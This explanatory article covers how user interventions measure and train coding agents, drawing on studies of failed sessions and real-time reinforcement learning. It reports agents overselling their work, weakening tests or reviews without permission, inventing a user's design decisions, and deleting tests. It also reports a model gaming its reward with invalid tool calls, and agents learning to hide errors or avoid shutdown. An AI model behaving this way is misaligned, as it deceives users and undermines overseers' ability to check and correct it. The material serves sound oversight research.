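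Reading only flagged sessions can also create a false trend. If a new version of the screening model flags half as many of the sessions with errors, the reported rate will fall from 1.6% to 0.8% even if the agent hasn't changed. The screen may also miss particular kinds of error. Transluce found it harder to detect "lying by omission", such as calling a change ready to merge without having started the required reviews, than active misbehavior. The judge has to check the entire transcript to spot an omission.

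A general success rating can also serve as a screen. The model that Baumann and colleagues used scored 12.5% of sessions below 50 out of 100. When people rated a separate set of 100 sessions, 12 had an average score below 50. The similar shares suggest that the model's overall rate of low scores is about right, but they don't show that the model and the people would pick the same sessions. The model also saw only the conversation and a summary of the tool calls, so it could give a high score to a session whose code did the wrong thing without any visible sign.

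### Failures that users didn't mention

In the ChatGPT conversations that Potts and Sudhof studied, 79% of failures drew no overt reaction, 12% were visible and 9% were mixed. Searching for complaints, corrections and negative comments would therefore have found only a small share of the failures.

They sorted the invisible failures into eight types. In the most common, "the walkaway", the user leaves abruptly. In "the silent mismatch", the AI gives a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant. In "the confidence trap", it gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. An auditor of agent sessions can look for mismatches by comparing the request with the final state, and for misplaced confidence by testing the agent's claims. A walkaway is weaker evidence of failure, because people also leave when they have what they need.

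Potts and Sudhof began by reading conversations themselves, but AI models produced the final labels. Three models tagged each conversation with signals, such as the user expressing frustration. Two of the models then decided whether the conversation had failed, using only a short report of those signals. They agreed in 94% of cases, with a kappa of 0.84. When they read the conversations instead of the report, kappa fell to 0.62. The higher figure may partly reflect their use of the same report, since an error in it could have led both models to the same wrong label. The agreement therefore doesn't establish how often the labels were right, and 79% is a rough estimate.

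The researchers also gave 2,000 of the old single-message requests to four newer models. By the same labelling method, failures fell from 41.7% of replies to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that was almost guaranteed because no user was there to react to the new replies. One of the four models, Claude Opus 4.6, also did the labelling. Potts and Sudhof argue that Opus could reliably detect failures in the original conversations because it was far more capable than the models in them. That argument doesn't apply when Opus judges its own replies or those of the other three models.

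Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Potts and Sudhof suggest that experts dominate this field and can easily check the results, so they spot mistakes and point them out. In fields where users complain less, an audit is likely to find that the intervention rate misses a larger share of errors.

### How often coding agents overstate their success

Transluce examined 8,600 sessions from the SWE-chat collection and its own staff's use of coding agents. It looked for *overselling*, in which the agent leads the user to believe the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence supports. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. It also found severe *monitor evasion* in 1.9% of sessions, where the agent weakened a test, review or other check without permission.

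A language model reviewed each session in the same three steps. It listed the agent's claims about its work, looked for evidence of each claim in the transcript, and assessed whether the claims would have misled a reasonable user. "All tests pass" counts as overselling if a test failed or the agent never ran the tests. A warning excuses a claim only if it names the specific gap, as in "I couldn't test the browser page".

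In one severe case, a workflow required the agent to interview the user about a project's design. The question tool was broken and returned an empty answer all sixteen times. Each time, the agent invented a choice for the user. It wrote these choices into a file of settled decisions and committed the file. In a milder case, the agent had written a menu link and the release had succeeded, but it listed the link as "verified working" even though it couldn't open the page the link was on.

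The 1.8% figure probably underestimates severe overselling. Transluce told the judge to rate a case as severe only if the transcript contained strong evidence, and had a second model argue against each severe finding. These checks remove false alarms but don't find cases the judge missed. Transluce compared the judge with a small set of hand-labelled sessions but doesn't report a detection rate for correcting the figure. The researchers also lacked the full code, so they couldn't always tell how much a skipped test mattered.

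Almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion came from one person's sessions, possibly because that person had written unusually explicit rules about code review. Without those cases, the rate would be about 1%. Projects with stricter rules can look worse because an agent can only evade a review if someone has asked for one.

Transluce included sessions in which users objected, so these figures are not rates of missed errors. In one of them, the user whose decisions the agent had invented soon asked where the answers came from, and the agent admitted making them up. To estimate missed errors, someone would have to apply the same procedure only to sessions without interventions. SWE-chat would be a good place to start because it links sessions to the code users committed, so a reviewer could run new tests on that code instead of relying on the transcript.

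## Training agents on corrections, and lowering the rate without lowering errors

Companies can use interventions to train agents as well as to measure them. Such training makes the intervention rate harder to interpret, because an agent may learn to provoke fewer interventions without making fewer errors.

Suppose the programmer stops the agent as it rewrites the tests, types "fix the code, not the tests", and accepts the second attempt. The model's developer can train on this in several ways. The simplest is to give the interrupted turn a negative reward, which makes the model less likely to act that way again. The developer can also train the model to prefer the second attempt to the first, or use the programmer's message as feedback.

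A single negative reward for a whole turn is crude because it discourages every tool call, even if only the last of 60 was wrong. Users also interrupt for reasons other than agent error, so penalizing every interruption would punish some good work. Comparing the attempts before and after a correction provides more information, but the second may be better only because the user supplied a fact or changed the goal. Training on that pair would teach the agent to guess things the user hadn't yet told it.

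### Learning from the user's next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, propose a method that needs no ratings and no second attempt. In one of their examples, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains about the extra words. The method then works as follows:

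1. Add the complaint to the original prompt as a "future user message" that should guide the answer.
2. Go through the model's original answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculate how likely the model was to produce each token with and without the complaint.
3. Score each token by the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.
4. Adjust the model so that tokens with positive scores become more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

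*score = log(probability with the complaint ÷ probability without it)*

If the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 60% to 90%, that token scores +0.4. If it lowers the probability of the comma that follows from 40% to 4%, the comma scores −2.3. The model therefore learns to keep the answer and drop the extra words after it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this on small chat models, not agents, using about 14,000 real conversations that others had selected for signs of feedback. The model Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test that compares its answers with another model's, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on the first test but lost 1.2 points on difficult mathematics and coding problems. With unselected conversations, Qwen3-8B gained less on both tests and got slightly worse at the mathematics and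 coding problems.

The method needs a follow-up message to learn from, so the researchers left out the roughly 6,000 of the 20,000 selected conversations that had none. When a user changed the subject, the scores were close to zero and occasionally slightly positive. So if a user misses an error and moves on to the next task, the training does nothing to correct the error and may even reinforce it. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method alone can't distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behavior.

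### What Cursor's model learned from live users

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of people using it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company turns those reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for deterioration, and releases the new version.

In a comparison using Composer 1.5, the training raised the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Either better code or less checking by users could explain both changes. The figures may not apply to the current product, because *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes a later version, Composer 2.5.

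Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards by deliberately making invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so these failures never counted against the model. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

In the other case, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. This would have sharply reduced how often it edited anything, but Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

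Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with live users than with simulated tasks, because people who need working code are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. The argument is good when users can see the failure, but they say that users currently respond to an edit within about an hour, while a security weakness may go unnoticed for months. The company expects feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, since users will judge a finished result. Users will also have more work to check at once.

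### Five agents and one penalty

Suppose a developer deducts one point for every interruption and gives no other reward. As in the earlier worked example, 20 of every 100 turns contain an error that matters. Users notice the error in 10 of those turns and interrupt 8 of them because of it. They interrupt another 2 turns for unrelated reasons.

| What the agent has learned | Score | Correct results | Errors nobody stopped |
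|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | −10 | 80 | 12 |
| To make half as many errors | −6 | 90 | 6 |
| To make errors harder to see | −6 | 80 | 16 |
| To finish before users can react | −6 | 80 | 16 |
| To decline the 20 hardest requests | −6 | 70 | 6 |

In the third row, users notice only 5 errors. In the fourth, they still notice 10 but interrupt in time for only 4 of them. In the last row, we assume that half the errors came from the hardest requests.

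All four changes earn the agent the same four points, so the reward doesn't favor better work. Training may instead produce whichever change is easiest to learn, and writing "all tests pass" is easier than making them pass. Penalizing pushback as well would reduce the gain from finishing quickly, but an agent could still raise its score by hiding errors or avoiding hard work, and one that declined every request would get a perfect score.

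### When tired approvals become training data

Approvals can also mislead training. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which the developer counts a tired user's careless approval as a success. Training may then favor confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, even if no developer intends this.

Suppose attentive users approve 90% of detailed plans and 70% of vague ones, while tired users approve 80% of detailed plans and 98% of vague ones. If 80% of users are attentive, users overall approve 88% of detailed plans and 76% of vague ones, so training that rewards approval favors detailed plans. If only 40% are attentive, the figures are 84% and 87%, and the same reward rule favors vague plans.

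Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk and don't report observing it in agents. Their supporting evidence, mainly from chat, includes users' preference for agreeable answers and a study in which users favorably rated conversations that left their beliefs or actions less well aligned with reality. These findings show that approval can reward the wrong behavior, but they don't show that training on agent approvals has made users less careful. Cursor's two cases are more direct evidence that a coding model can learn to exploit a reward based on live use, though neither involved tired users.

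### Training an agent not to avoid interruptions

An agent can learn to avoid being stopped even if its reward never mentions interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in. Ignoring the time the robot takes to go out, outdoor work yields an average reward of 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. A coding agent could similarly learn to avoid database work because users often stop it there.

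"Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016) studies how a robot can learn as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. It treats an interruption as a temporary replacement for the robot's own choice of action. Whether this works depends on the learning method. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the robot will take the best available action next. Sarsa uses the action that actually came next, including a forced shutdown. In a simplified version of the example, Q-learning gives outdoor work a value of 1 and Sarsa gives it 0.5. Replacing the forced action in Sarsa's calculation with the one the robot would have chosen fixes the problem.

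The proof for these two methods assumes that the reward is correct, that the robot can get from any situation to any other, and that it keeps trying every action. The stop button must also sometimes fail during learning, with a chance of failure that shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, a robot stopped every time it went outside could never learn how much reward it could get there. The guarantee applies only in the long run, and Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether it could easily extend to policy-search methods. Developers commonly train language models with methods from this family, and Kleine Buening and colleagues use one too.

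Langlois and Everitt (2021) explain in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that an agent's incentive to avoid correction depends on the training method. An algorithm that simply searches for the behavior with the highest total reward has an incentive to seek situations with less oversight, for example by disabling an off switch, and to choose actions that don't trigger a restriction. Q-learning has neither incentive, but it also ignores other things that change its actions, so it won't learn to avoid damaging itself.

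This conflicts with training on corrections. An agent that learns as though interruptions never happen can't learn from them that it made a mistake, so the developer needs another source of information about errors.

### When an agent benefits from an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyzes when an agent would have an incentive to leave its off switch working. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. It aims to do what is best for the person but isn't sure what that is.

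Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that its action is worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, proposing the action is worth 7, because the person will stop it whenever it would do harm. If the person decides wrongly 20% of the time, proposing is still worth 4.4.

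The result changes if the agent is 95% sure that the action is good. Acting at once is then worth 8.5 and asking the same fallible person is worth 7.4, so the agent does better by not asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off. Asking also has no benefit if approval fatigue leads a person to approve everything, because proposing an action is then worth exactly as much as taking it.

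The incentive therefore depends on the agent sharing the person's interests, being uncertain about them, and expecting the person to decide reasonably well. Asking must also carry no penalty. In the first example, the agent expects the person to stop it 30% of the time, so if training deducted more than 20 points for each stop, the expected penalty would exceed the 6 points gained by asking.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when an agent knows things a person doesn't, always asking may not be the best policy, even if the person is perfectly rational. In the paper's example, only the user knows which of two operating systems a computer runs, and only the agent knows which system its file-deletion code suits. Code for the wrong system may fail harmlessly or crash the computer. If the agent always asks before running the code, the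 average payoff is 1. If it asks only when the code could cause a crash, the average payoff is 1.75.

If the agent could tell the user which code it had, the user could make the right choice every time, and asking would be worth 2. This is a reason for permission prompts to explain what a command will do. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, can sometimes make the agent defer less.

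Developers don't usually build coding agents to maximize a user's unknown preferences the way these models assume, so the results are more useful as a list of conditions to check than as a prediction of what an agent will do.

### Letting software make the corrections

Software can also lower the intervention rate by correcting the agent before a person needs to. *Wink* describes a system at Meta that reads a coding agent's work every few steps and looks for ignored instructions, unrequested changes, repetitive loops and failed tool calls. If it finds a problem, it inserts advice, hidden from the user, into the agent's conversation.

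Meta's classifiers found at least one of these problems in 29.2% of about 42,800 recorded runs. Ignored instructions were the most common, at 16%, followed by tool failures at 14%. Meta then ran the system on half of its live traffic for 15 days, which produced the 4.2% fall in engineers' interventions per session. The rate of failed tool calls also fell, from 5.29% to 5.07%, and the agent used 5.3% fewer tokens per session.

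In a separate test, the system flagged a problem in 15.1% of its checks when it gave advice and in 18.6% when it only monitored the agent. The same detector triggered the advice and measured the improvement, so it could have missed mistakes that the advice caused. Meta also had a model judge whether the agent recovered in the next 15 steps. The model judged that the agent recovered in 91% of runs with one piece of advice and 79% of runs with several. To count as recovered, the agent had to stop the flagged behavior and make progress, but its final code didn't have to be correct. Some agents would have recovered without advice.

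The fall in tool failures makes it more plausible that the agent worked better. But loops and failed calls also alert users to trouble. If software removes them and leaves a wrong result, users may intervene less because the error is harder to see. A company using such a system should log its hidden corrections and check the finished code. The system's advice can also add to users' work, because an agent that has drifted from its instructions may end its turn to ask what to do.

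*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* measured final results more directly. Across six programs, the managing agents in its translation system asked for outside help 125 times. The agent that stands in for the user resolved 96 of these requests, mostly common problems such as badly formatted output or temporary service errors. The other 29 reached a person, who usually needed about five minutes for each. Ten concerned what the task required, and six concerned agents that had strayed from their task. In one case, an agent had deleted 21 tests.

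All six translations passed every test available to the system. They passed between 62% and 92% of the additional tests that the researchers had written and the agents never saw. Across all six programs, about a quarter of these hidden tests failed, and an audit that reused the original tests would have missed those failures.

The researchers also compared the full system, which translates a program in stages, with a simpler version that translates it all at once:

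| Program | Full system: interventions | Full system: hidden tests passed | Simpler version: interventions | Simpler version: hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| picoc | 4 | 70% | 2 | 49% |
| mujs with old security flaws | 4 | 78% | 1 | 66% |
| pocketpy, first attempt | 11 | 62% | 0 | 15% |
| awk | 1 | 79% | 6 | 72% |
| gnu-bc | 1 | 79% | 6 | 67% |
| mujs | 4 | 75% | 12 | 66% |
| wren | 8 | 92% | 13 | 86% |

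The simpler version always did worse on the hidden tests, but it needed fewer interventions in three cases and more in four. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact differences are uncertain. The pocketpy attempt with no interventions was the worst. At first, the agent ran the original program instead of translating it. After another agent caught this, the manager declared the task too complex and gave up. In a second attempt, with that option removed, the manager told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed.

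### Choosing a safer training target

A better target is the quality of the finished work, as established by an audit. In the example with five agents, suppose auditors find every error, and the developer gives one point for each correct result and deducts half a point for each error:

| What the agent has learned | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 70 |
| To make half as many errors | 85 |
| To make errors harder to see | 70 |
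| To finish before users can react | 70 |
| To decline the 20 hardest requests | 65 |

Now only the agent that makes fewer errors gains. A large enough deduction for errors would again reward the agent for declining hard requests, though that may be the right behavior if a mistake would do serious harm.

The target also depends on how many errors the auditors find. Suppose they find only 60% and count the rest as correct results. The original agent then scores 82, and one that makes half as many errors scores 91. But an agent that disguises its errors so that auditors find only 40% scores 88, which is two thirds of that gain, though it makes just as many errors as the original. Auditors therefore need evidence that the agent can't influence, such as hidden tests, and the company should keep some of those tests out of training.

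Interventions can still help the company find problems. If interruptions fall but audited errors don't, the company can check whether turns have become shorter, whether the agent declines more requests or asks more questions, and whether its summaries omit more failures. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking whether the agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as users tire. They accept training on users' preferences only if someone compares approvals with an independent measure of how well people are overseeing the agent.

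The company should also keep a random group of users out of the training data, because a model can adapt quickly to the people it learns from. In an experiment by Kleine Buening and colleagues, after only 50 interactions with one simulated user, a model gave answers that judges preferred to its original version's more than 85% of the time. If audited errors decrease for users in the training data but not for the others, the model may have learned those users' habits instead of becoming more reliable.

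If an agent learned to hide errors from everyone, both groups' intervention rates would fall, so comparing the rates alone would not reveal the problem. Auditors therefore need to review sessions from the excluded group too. The company should exclude whole users, not individual sessions, and exclude the same users when it trains the next version.
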